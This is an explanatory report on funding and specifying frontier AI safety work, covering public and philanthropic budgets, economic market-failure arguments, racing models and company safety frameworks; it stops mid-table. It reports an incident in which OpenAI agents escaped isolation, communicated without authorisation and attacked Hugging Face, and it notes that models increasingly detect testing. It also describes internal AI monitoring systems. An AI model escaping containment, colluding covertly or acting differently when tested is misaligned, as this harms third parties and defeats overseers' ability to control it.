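# Who should fund and specify frontier AI safety work: developers, their first customers or the state?

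## What frontier AI safety work is and who pays for it now

Frontier AI safety work is research, engineering and testing intended to keep the most capable AI systems from causing serious harm. Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some of the harm would come from misuse, such as an amateur using a model to help make a biological weapon. Some would come from AI systems that act against the intentions of the people running them. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports such a case from 2026, in which AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks on computers without a human prompt at each step) escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another and mounted a multi-day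 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

Someone has to pay to prevent such things, and someone, not necessarily the same party, has to decide how much prevention is enough. The US government has largely left both to the industry, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes. Britain has built up a public testing body, and a handful of charities pay for outside evaluation.

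### Four kinds of work

The most familiar kind of safety work concerns one particular model and does little directly to protect other companies' systems. A developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, puts filters around it and watches how it behaves in use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has about 30,000 AI agents running at once on its main internal platform. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters, September 2026) reports that a monitor screens every action those agents take before it goes ahead, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews the records afterwards and passes about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

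General research differs because any developer can use the results. Much of it is called alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. Economists would call a published alignment method a public good because one user does not use it up and nobody can easily keep others from using it. The Alignment Project funds this research. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, announced the project in the summer of 2025 and leads it. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers also get access to computing power and mentoring from AISI's scientists. The backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services,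 Canadian and Australian public bodies, and several philanthropies. The expert advisory board that leads the work includes a scientist from Google DeepMind.

Safety work also includes testing models and, increasingly, the companies that make them. Organisations outside the developer that do this testing are called evaluators. METR, a Californian nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether they might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. Other evaluators specialise in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. Most outside testing covers only the model, but an embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how this access lets an evaluator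 watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff.

Writing safety standards is a separate job from testing models. A standard sets out the tests a model must undergo, the result it must achieve and what must happen if it falls short. METR did some early work on standards when it prototyped an approach in which developers scale their safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies that build on the idea. Part of AISI's newest funding is also for developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But large gaps remain. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

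### Four roles

Discussions of who is "responsible" for AI safety tend to conflate four jobs that different parties can do. Funding safety work means paying for it. Specifying it means deciding what work must be done and what result is good enough. Performing it means doing the work, and checking it means making sure that the performer did it properly and that the result met the specification.

Before releasing a model, a developer may want to know whether it would help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen. A government institute could specify the test's tasks, the conditions under which the model attempts them and the score above which the developer must add safeguards before release. A charitable foundation could pay for the scientists' time and the computing. A biosecurity nonprofit could run the test and grade the answers. An embedded evaluator could then check that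 the developer released the same model that was tested, with the same safeguards, and reported the score honestly.

The example is hypothetical, but each part of it has a counterpart in practice. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report of October 2026, describes a three-tier system at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Those at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is at the top tier, with company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. SecureBio's position shows a limit to dividing the roles, because even when an outside body tests with complete integrity, the public may learn nothing if the developer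 can withhold the result.

In some industries a single body holds several of the roles. The Associated Press contrasts AI with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a US federal agency, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. The United States has no such body for frontier AI, and the role most often vacant is specifying the work. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release its GPT-5.6 model to the public yet, because of concern about cyberattacks. Officials were to approve access customer by customer during a preview period. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, welcomed the intervention but pointed out that the government had no defined standards or benchmarks for what makes a model safe to release. Without them, a developer cannot know what further work would satisfy officials.

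### What the money buys at present

Developers' own spending is probably the largest item and the hardest to see. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its planned share sale did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic has instead published the share of its research compute (the computing power used to train and run models) that goes to safety, one of a set of indicators proposed in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In one sample week in July 2026, safety received about 6% of the compute for AI research and about 12% of the compute for research that AI itself carried out.

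Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Compute is also an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people than on machines. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), drawing on the later, public version of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If all of that had gone into research, 6% would be about $540 million. This is only a loose ceiling, and the true figure must be lower, because part of the money went to running Claude for paying customers. The calculation also leaves out salaries. Anthropic has suggested that other developers publish the same measurements, but there is no standard method for taking them, so two companies' percentages could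 easily measure different things.

Spending by public bodies is easier to account for, though the source for AISI's annual budget of about £66 million is weak, an opinion column in Mint. The figure is roughly consistent with other reporting. The Associated Press reports that AISI's American counterpart has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million, or £60 million, for AISI. The American body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

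METR is funded by donations. Its first sizable grant came through The Audacious Project, an initiative that brings donors together to fund large proposals. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) gives the amounts, which the table lists alongside the other figures.

| Date | Payer | Recipient | Sum | What the money buys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample week, July 2026 | Anthropic | Its own safety work | No sum in the draft prospectus; about 6% of AI research compute | Safety research and engineering | Soni; The Indian Express |
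| Annual, 2026 | UK government | AISI | About £66 million a year | Testing of frontier models, research | Mint |
| October 2026 | UK government | AISI | An additional £120 million, no period given | Testing, research and technical standards | HM Treasury |
| Annual, 2026 | US government | CAISSI | $10 million a year | Assessment of new AI systems | Associated Press |
| February 2026 | Governments, companies and philanthropies, OpenAI among them | Alignment Project | Over £27 million, of which £5.6 million from OpenAI | Grants for general alignment research | Department for Science, Innovation & Technology |
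| October 2024 | Donors, through The Audacious Project | METR | About $17 million, out of $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND | Tests for dangerous capabilities | METR |
| Reported September 2026 | Donors | METR | Commitments of about $71 million over six months | Work on autonomous capabilities, monitoring, risk assessments and incidents | Business Standard |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Capacity for embedded evaluation | At least $1 billion expected over five years | Independent evaluation of frontier AI | Anthropic |
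| September 2026 | Accenture, a consulting firm | Capacity for embedded evaluation | At least $1 billion expected over five years | The same | Anthropic |

The public sums are small next to the cost of building frontier models. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $49 million a day in the first half of 2026. AISI's annual budget would cover less than two days of that, and CAISSI's about five hours. This comparison shows how easily one developer can outspend either body, but it does not by itself show that either is short of money, because testing a model costs far less than building it. If Anthropic invests the $1 billion it expects to, it will spend an average of $200 million a year, more than twice AISI's present budget. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but says the money should come from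 pooled or government sources in the long run.

The rows cannot be added up because they mix annual budgets with one-off grants, and money already in hand with what two companies expect to spend. Some rows also overlap. AISI is one of METR's donors, and OpenAI's £5.6 million, about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funds, passes through a government-led programme. Some support is not cash. METR accepts no money from AI companies and turns down donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models, so developers bear part of the cost of its tests.

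Safety work is short of researchers as well as money. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was struggling to hire researchers even after raising substantial funds. It had around 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

British figures need care because reports of the October 2026 package often describe all of it as spending on AI security, as CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* does. The package comes to around £600 million, of which £120 million is for AISI. HM Treasury gives no period for that sum, which would nearly triple the Institute's annual budget if spent in one year but add less than half if spread over four. Another £165 million is for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up vaccine development. This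 defends against attacks from any source but does not make frontier models safer. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the laboratory up to £200 million more, which Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* says they will give as credits, access to models and technical support. The rest of the package pays for cyber defence, chip design, economic research and regional schemes. The Budget that followed contained one more item that would count as safety work, £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

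Funding from outside the developers goes mostly to testing. The Alignment Project and some of AISI's budget pay for general research. The table has no separate line for standards, although every test depends on someone deciding what counts as a pass.

### First customers and the four positions

The table omits first customers, who could also pay. A first customer is a buyer who commits early enough to influence a product's design or testing. In aviation, an airline that does this with a new type of aircraft is called a launch customer. In AI, a first customer might be a bank, a hospital group or a defence ministry. It might also be a deployer, a business that builds a developer's model into its own product or operations.

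Customers count as first customers in this report if they make a purchase depend on safety work that they have specified. Early access and high spending are not enough on their own. The companies that got GPT-5.6 during its preview had no evident say in how OpenAI tested it. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the twelve months to September 2026. Their payments help to cover whatever Anthropic spends on safety, so in that sense customers already fund the work.

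Governments can be first customers too. The British package contains an additional £60 million, by the Treasury's figure, for a procurement scheme under which the state buys research and development, partly in AI security and assurance. *Budget Bytes*, from the trade body techUK, puts the sum at £80 million and describes the scheme as a demand-side mechanism to help smaller firms. The scheme is a way of bringing new security products to market. This is quite different from setting conditions on the purchase of a frontier model, but in both cases the buyer uses an early order to shape a product.

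There are four competing positions on who should pay for safety work and who should specify it. Some people argue that developers should do both because they create the risk and know their own systems best. Others favor first customers, who can refuse to buy a model until it passes tests they have chosen. Supporters of the state argue that only a government can both raise taxes for work that benefits everyone and compel every developer to meet the same requirements. Advocates of a pooled fund would collect money from many firms and let a body that none of those firms controls decide how to spend it.

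## Why AI firms may buy too little safety

People who look to customers, the state or a pooled fund all suspect that developers left to themselves would do too little safety work. Economists call it a market failure when people pursuing their own interests leave undone something worth more than it costs. Judging whether AI has such a failure requires a definition of how much safety work is enough. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a standard work in the economics of accident law, defines the efficient level of care as the level that minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. If a company spends x on precautions, p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident and L is the harm an accident would do, the efficient x minimises x + p(x)L. Spending should continue until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm.

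A company applies a different test. It stops spending on safety when one more dollar would save or earn the company itself less than a dollar. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that both tests give the same answer if markets work well and everyone knows how much harm a product is likely to do. They also argued that AI companies' incentives to be careful looked weaker than those in other industries. Five mechanisms could make a developer stop too soon, and they affect different kinds of safety work.

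### Harm to people outside the sale

In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles because of a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who had bought the cars. Askell and colleagues use the recall to illustrate an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so does not affect its price. Car buyers will pay for brakes that protect them. Pedestrians would be willing to pay something too, but they are not part of the sale, so the manufacturer has less reason to spend money on protecting them.

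AI can harm many such outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, gives the example of a system that lets people make intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The victim is harmed but has no part in setting the price the user pays the developer. Similarly, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI had secured its tests.

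The externality most affects safeguards against misuse. A customer who buys a model to write software gets nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from making a pathogen, and may be annoyed if it blocks an innocent question about biology. Microsoft faced a similar problem with facial recognition. Safeguards against abusive surveillance would have cost the company more than they returned if nobody could hold it liable. Askell and colleagues interpret this as the reason Microsoft asked for regulation that would also bind its competitors. Future generations are in an even weaker position than today's bystanders because they cannot sue a company or stop buying from it.

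The best reply is that harm to outsiders often also hurts the company that caused it. Customers leave after scandals, victims sue and legislators write new rules. A large enough disaster would also harm the developer's own customers and staff. Developers also employ people who do not want to hurt anyone, and Askell and colleagues stress that they treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to examine a bad case. These restraints work well when harm is quick, visible and easy to trace, but badly for something like a gradual loss of trust in online information, to which many companies contribute a little. Even when one victim suffers a clear injury, responsibility may be split among the model's developer, the business that built an application on it and the user. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether current liability law can handle such cases.

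### Research that rivals can use for free

Knowledge is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to reuse. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained the problem this creates for a market. Keeping anyone from using an existing result is wasteful, but a company that lets everyone use it cannot recover what it spent. Richard Nelson had made a related argument about basic science in 1959. Research does most good when its results circulate without restriction, but a business will pay for it only if it can capture the gains. Relying on business for basic science would therefore mean accepting very large firms with interests in many technologies and near-monopolies in several markets. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) extends the point to applied work, where improvements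 to products and processes also benefit firms that did not pay for them.

Suppose that a new method for detecting deception in AI models would cost 100 to develop, in any unit of money, and would be worth 40 to each of five developers. Its total value would be 200, twice its cost, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose 60, so none does. If all five paid 20, each would gain 20. But a developer would gain 40 if it paid nothing and the other four paid 25 each. Each developer therefore has a reason to hold back, whether or not it expects the others to pay.

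Even developers who cooperated perfectly would buy too little safety if the public also benefited from it. Five developers would not fund a method that costs 300 and is worth 200 to them together, although it might be worth another 1,000 to everyone else. An agreement among developers solves their failure to share costs but not this externality, which is a separate problem.

The free-rider problem affects general alignment research, published testing methods and the writing of standards, but hardly affects a filter tuned to one company's model. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) treats safe AI as a public good for the whole world, like a stable climate, so governments can free-ride on one another much as companies do. The paper distinguishes safety from the resources needed to produce it. Computing power, money and skilled researchers are scarce,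 and whoever holds them can deny them to others. A safety method falls between the two, because its inventor can keep it secret for a time but the idea tends to spread.

Economists who study public goods point out that one party will sometimes fund a good alone because its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost. If one of the five developers stood to gain 120 from the detection method, it would spend the 100 and let the others use the result. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues apply his idea to states, which might set and enforce safety standards for their own reasons and so benefit everyone, though they add that great powers acting separately could also intensify the competition between them. A leading developer running tens of thousands of agents could likewise gain enough from monitoring methods to fund them alone.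 It is less likely to gain enough from research that will matter only to systems several years away, when another company may be in the lead.

There are also more general doubts about public support for research. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American support for computing, acknowledges serious theoretical objections but finds that the empirical record supports the usual presumption that too little money goes into expanding knowledge without government support. This presumption concerns research as a whole, so it does not establish how large the shortfall is in any one field, or whether public money adds to private money.

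### Damages that no firm could pay

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful only up to the value of their assets. Shavell calls a party judgment-proof if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, since either takes everything. In his model, a risk-neutral company minimises x + p(x)y, where x is its spending on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident and y is its assets. The efficient level of spending minimises x + p(x)L, where L is the harm. Because y is smaller than L, the company stops spending on precautions sooner.

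The amounts at stake in AI could be very large. If a model had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, a precaution that halved that chance would reduce expected harm by half a percent of $5 trillion, or $25 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so the precaution would save it at most half a percent of that, or $5 billion. If the precaution cost $10 billion, the developer would refuse it, and society would forgo a net gain of $15 billion. The developer would have to be worth $2 trillion to break even on the precaution. Even the $5 billion figure assumes that a court would certainly hold the developer responsible. If the chance of that were one in five, the precaution would be worth only $1 billion to the developer.

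Limited assets also distort the decision whether to build something at all. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. In the AI example, the expected harm without the precaution is $50 billion, but the developer would expect to pay only $10 billion of it. It would therefore release a model worth $20 billion to itself even if the model was worth nothing to anyone else.

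Developers have too little incentive to protect against rare catastrophes. A developer can pay for the damage from many small failures, so it has a strong reason to prevent them. It has much less reason to study whether a model could help start a pandemic, because beyond a certain point additional deaths would not increase the amount it pays.

Shavell points out that a negligence rule softens the problem. Under this rule, a company that has taken due care owes nothing, so care removes its whole expected liability instead of merely reducing it. If due care included the $10 billion precaution, taking it would save the developer 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. A developer that would otherwise have refused the precaution would then break even. But this requires a court to know what due care is for a frontier model, and nobody has yet settled what safety work is enough.

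*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* considers how companies unable to pay for the harm they cause may, under certain conditions, be too careful. One possible reason is that if disaster struck, the company would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway. At a 1% risk, a dollar of precaution therefore costs it only about 99 cents. In the AI example, this discount is far too small to outweigh the cap on the developer's losses. That would require assets worth about 99% of the possible harm, and the developer's are worth only 20%. The paper also argues that excessive care cannot arise when precautions reduce only the size of an accident and not its likelihood.

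### Buyers who cannot tell safe from unsafe

The argument so far holds even if customers are perfectly informed, because they would still pay nothing to protect strangers. But most customers are not well informed, which weakens even the market for safety that protects them.

George Akerlof described the mechanism in 1970 using the market for used cars, where buyers cannot tell good cars from "lemons". Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a safe AI service, which costs $85 to provide, and $60 for an unsafe one, which costs $50. If buyers could tell them apart, the safe service would be more profitable, because $35 of extra work adds $40 of value. If they cannot, and believe that half the services are safe, they will offer about $80. The safe provider then loses $5 on each sale, so it leaves the market or, more plausibly for a software company, stops doing the safety work that buyers cannot see.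 Buyers come to expect this and offer $60.

Askell and colleagues expect buyers of complex AI systems to be unable to judge them, just as airline passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's software. Published test scores are of limited help. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which language models adjusted to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models. The scores would not have helped a buyer choose between them. Models have also become better at recognising when someone is testing them.

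The used-car dealer in Akerlof's story knows which cars are bad, but an AI developer cannot give reliable numerical assurances about its own model's behaviour. It still knows far more than its customers about training data, internal test results and problems during development. An overconfident developer will spend too little on safety without deceiving anybody. Full disclosure would not be enough to correct this, because part of the missing knowledge does not yet exist. Someone would have to do the research into measurement, and every developer could then use the results for free.

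Sellers in other trades overcome buyers' ignorance with warranties, certificates and reputations. Disappointed customers do not come back, which matters to a company that plans to be in business for decades. This argument is convincing for frequent faults, such as invented legal citations or broken code, but weak for rare ones. A system with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and during that time its reputation would be as good as that of a system with no such risk.

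### Racing

Competition can reduce safety even among developers that would all prefer to be more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

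When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that trims its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e to it, so it expects to gain εse/μ. It also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, so it expects to lose ε/n. Teams trim until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or take full precautions if that figure is 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Safety falls as the number of teams n or the enmity e rises. It increases with μ, because when μ is high the winner depends mostly on skill, and cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning.

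Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a race with μ = 2, in which differences in capability can count for twice as much as differences in precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If all teams know everyone's |
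|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

To its builders' surprise, the model's most careful teams are those that know nothing about capabilities, while a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. However, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that a 2022 model by Emery-Xu and others found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Extra teams can help if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because more entrants make it likelier that the winner is highly capable and has no need to take risks.

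The percentages depend entirely on the assumptions and cannot be used to predict what actual companies will do. The model's race has one finishing line and one winner, with no customers, courts or regulators. Askell and colleagues doubt that several of these features match real AI development. The race may have no end, so that companies compete repeatedly and can punish or reward one another's conduct. Being first may not be worth much, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, but they do not compete by abandoning safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers have already made carelessness expensive for drug companies.

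For AI, Askell and colleagues treat racing as a collective action problem, in which all would gain from cooperating but each expects to gain by not cooperating. To cooperate here means to keep up an acceptable level of safety work, and companies that do so can still compete on everything else. The paper names five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: each company thinks it probable that the others will be careful.
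- Shared upside: all do well if all are careful.
- Low exposure: a company that is careful alone does not lose much.
- Low advantage: a company that cuts corners alone does not gain much.
- Shared downside: all do badly if all cut corners.

In an invented example, two developers each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both cut corners. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the other earns 12. Each developer then does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so trusting its rival to be careful doesn't change its choice. If customers punish a lone corner-cutter so that it earns 8 instead of 12, being careful becomes the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If a regulator instead fines each corner-cutter 4, whatever the rival does, a lone corner-cutter also earns 8, but two corner-cutters earn nothing. Being careful is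 then the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will be careful too.

Racing does the most damage to safety work that delays a release. A developer that holds back a model for another two months of testing may lose customers to one that does not. Bengio and colleagues see a similar pressure on governments that regard AI as a strategic asset. Safety work done alongside development is affected less, though it still competes for researchers and computing power.

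### When safety sells

The main reply to all five arguments is that safety is often part of what customers are buying. Customers don't want a coding agent that deletes the wrong files, for example. If safer models are better models, developers will make them safer to attract customers, just as they make them faster.

Jensen and colleagues make this reply precise with a model in which developers divide computing power between performance and safety. A number called θ describes how the two interact. When θ is high, each gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe, and the developer faces a large "safety tax", the extra cost of a safe system over an equally capable unsafe one. When θ is close to zero or negative, the tax is small or absent. This could happen where only safe systems sell, as in the paper's example of self-driving cars. Suppose a developer doubles the computing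 power for both purposes and, before their interaction is counted, each output rises by a factor of about 1.4. At θ = 0, the odds of avoiding a disaster also rise by a factor of 1.4. At θ = 2, they fall by 29%, because the gain in performance adds more risk than the extra safety work removes. Jensen and colleagues think a substantial trade-off is probably the more likely case, but they have not measured it.

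Who should fund and specify safety work probably varies by the type of work, depending on how much of the benefit reaches the developer, directly or through the price its customers will pay.

| Safety work | What the developer gains | What the developer has little reason to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Making a model follow instructions reliably | A better product | Little, where customers notice errors |
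| Monitoring agents on its own systems | Protection of its code and data | Preventing harm that the agents do elsewhere |
| Blocking misuse | Fewer scandals and less risk of new rules | Protecting victims who are not customers |
| General alignment research | Better models, if the method also makes them more useful | Benefits to rivals |
| Studying rare catastrophes | Protection up to the value of the company | Preventing harm beyond that value |
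| Delaying a release for more tests | Fewer embarrassing faults | Anything that costs it the lead |
| Publishing bad test results | A name for honesty, in time | Informing buyers who may then go elsewhere |

The case for relying on the market is strongest for everyday reliability and weakest for misuse, where the dangerous user may be a paying customer and the safeguard makes the product worse for that customer.

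Some general alignment research makes models both safer and more useful, so developers may fund it for commercial reasons. But they would prefer that rivals not have methods that improve their products. Blomquist and colleagues note that countries may likewise keep safety tools to themselves when those tools also give them a technological advantage. The research most likely to attract private funding may therefore be the least likely to be shared, and a safety method that only one developer uses does not make other developers' models safer.

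There is little evidence on how these forces balance out. Bengio and colleagues write that market dynamics "may" separate companies' incentives from what society needs, but they do not quantify the gap. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they intend to manage the risks of more capable models. This suggests that developers take some steps without being forced to. Yet the same assessment finds limited evidence that voluntary measures work over the long term, partly because there is too little incident reporting to show whether companies apply them consistently. The five mechanisms give good reasons to expect a shortfall in certain kinds of safety work, but its size is an empirical question that they can't settle.

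### What each failure calls for

AI firms may buy too little safety for different reasons, and a remedy has to address the specific cause. Market failure alone therefore does not show that the state should pay, though people often infer that it does.

When harm falls on outsiders, the direct remedy is to make the developer pay for it, through damages or a tax, or to require safeguards by law. Either way, the developer still pays for the safety work. A subsidy could produce the same safeguards, but taxpayers would be paying the developer to reduce a risk it imposes on them.

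For firms whose assets are too small to cover the harm, Shavell considers compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, liability for parent companies and others with control over the firm, criminal penalties and direct regulation of safety. None of these has the state buying precautions, and each has a weakness. Regulation is limited by what the regulator knows. Compulsory insurance makes a firm careful if the insurer can see its precautions and charge accordingly, but otherwise it may make the firm less careful, since the insurer bears the loss. An insurer would have a poor view of a frontier developer's precautions, because so little about frontier models can yet be measured. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets may keep out firms that have few assets but ought to be allowed to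 operate.

Buyers who cannot recognise a safe product need information they can trust. Disclosure rules, outside tests and certificates could supply it, and developers, buyers or taxpayers could pay for them. Curbing the race between developers requires a commitment that binds all the leading ones at once, by agreement or by law, so that none falls behind by being careful. Funding a single careful developer would not curb the race and could intensify it.

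Jensen and colleagues illustrate the danger with cheap computing power, a common form of public support. A developer can use it for safety or performance, and the government cannot fully control which. In the version of their model where developers are identical, lower prices for everyone reduce safety whenever better performance adds to the difficulty of protecting systems faster than extra spending can offset. A subsidy large enough to put one developer far ahead raises safety, because that developer no longer has to hurry. A modest subsidy to a developer only somewhat more careful than its rivals often lowers safety by making the race closer.

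The failure is itself a shortage of funding in only one case, research that every developer can use. Someone besides a single developer has to contribute to that research, but it need not be the state. The five developers in the example could each put 20 into a common fund if something stopped them from dropping out. The state's advantage is that it can compel payment and count the benefit to the public as well as to the industry. A government convinced by all five arguments could therefore respond to the other four mainly by setting and enforcing rules, and leave developers to pay for the safety work.

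## The case for developers paying and setting the requirements

Developers probably pay for most safety work on frontier models already, and they largely decide how much is enough. Some people would leave both the funding and the requirements to them. Others, such as the law professor Gabriel Weil, would have developers fund the work but let courts decide what they owe when something goes wrong. Four arguments support making developers pay, though not all of them support letting developers set the requirements.

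One argument is the old principle that whoever creates a risk should bear its cost, which Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* applies to AI developers. Developers will pass some of the cost on in higher prices, so the people who benefit from a model also help pay to make it safe. But the principle settles only who should fund safety work, not who should set the requirements. Carmakers, for example, pay to meet safety standards that a federal agency wrote.

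Developers also have the models, the computing power to study them and many of the people who understand them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that would be very hard to run from outside. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they should pause the activity. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But part of the developers' advantage comes from their own decisions about whom to give access, and they can share that access, as Anthropic has done with METR.

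Rules written outside the companies may go out of date within months. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI is advancing "at a lightning pace" while legislation moves very slowly. Anthropic has had trouble keeping even its own rules current. It has issued nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often. A legislature could hardly have kept up with these changes, but it would not need to if the law set the required result and left the method open. In the same essay, however, Amodei asked for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

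The fourth argument is that nobody can add certain kinds of safety to a finished model. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it and how well anyone can see what is happening inside it. A customer can filter a model's answers and restrict what it can reach, but cannot change how it was trained. Some dangers also arise before a model has customers, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. This is a strong reason for developers to carry out the work, and it probably means that they must pay for much of it. It is a weaker reason for letting them choose the standard, since an outside body could demand evidence about a model's training before allowing the next stage to begin.

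### How a company safety framework works

Developers set out their own requirements in safety frameworks. Each developer describes a capability that would make a model dangerous, specifies the safeguards such a model needs, and appoints someone to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, including cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI judged that its Astra model might be that capable. It began monitoring all use of the model with tools and required its strictest security for any work involving Astra. Many workloads stayed paused until they met the new standard.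 OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

OpenAI can release a model it has rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. The rating determines the conditions for release, and OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it goes to outside users. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

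Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Capability threshold | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
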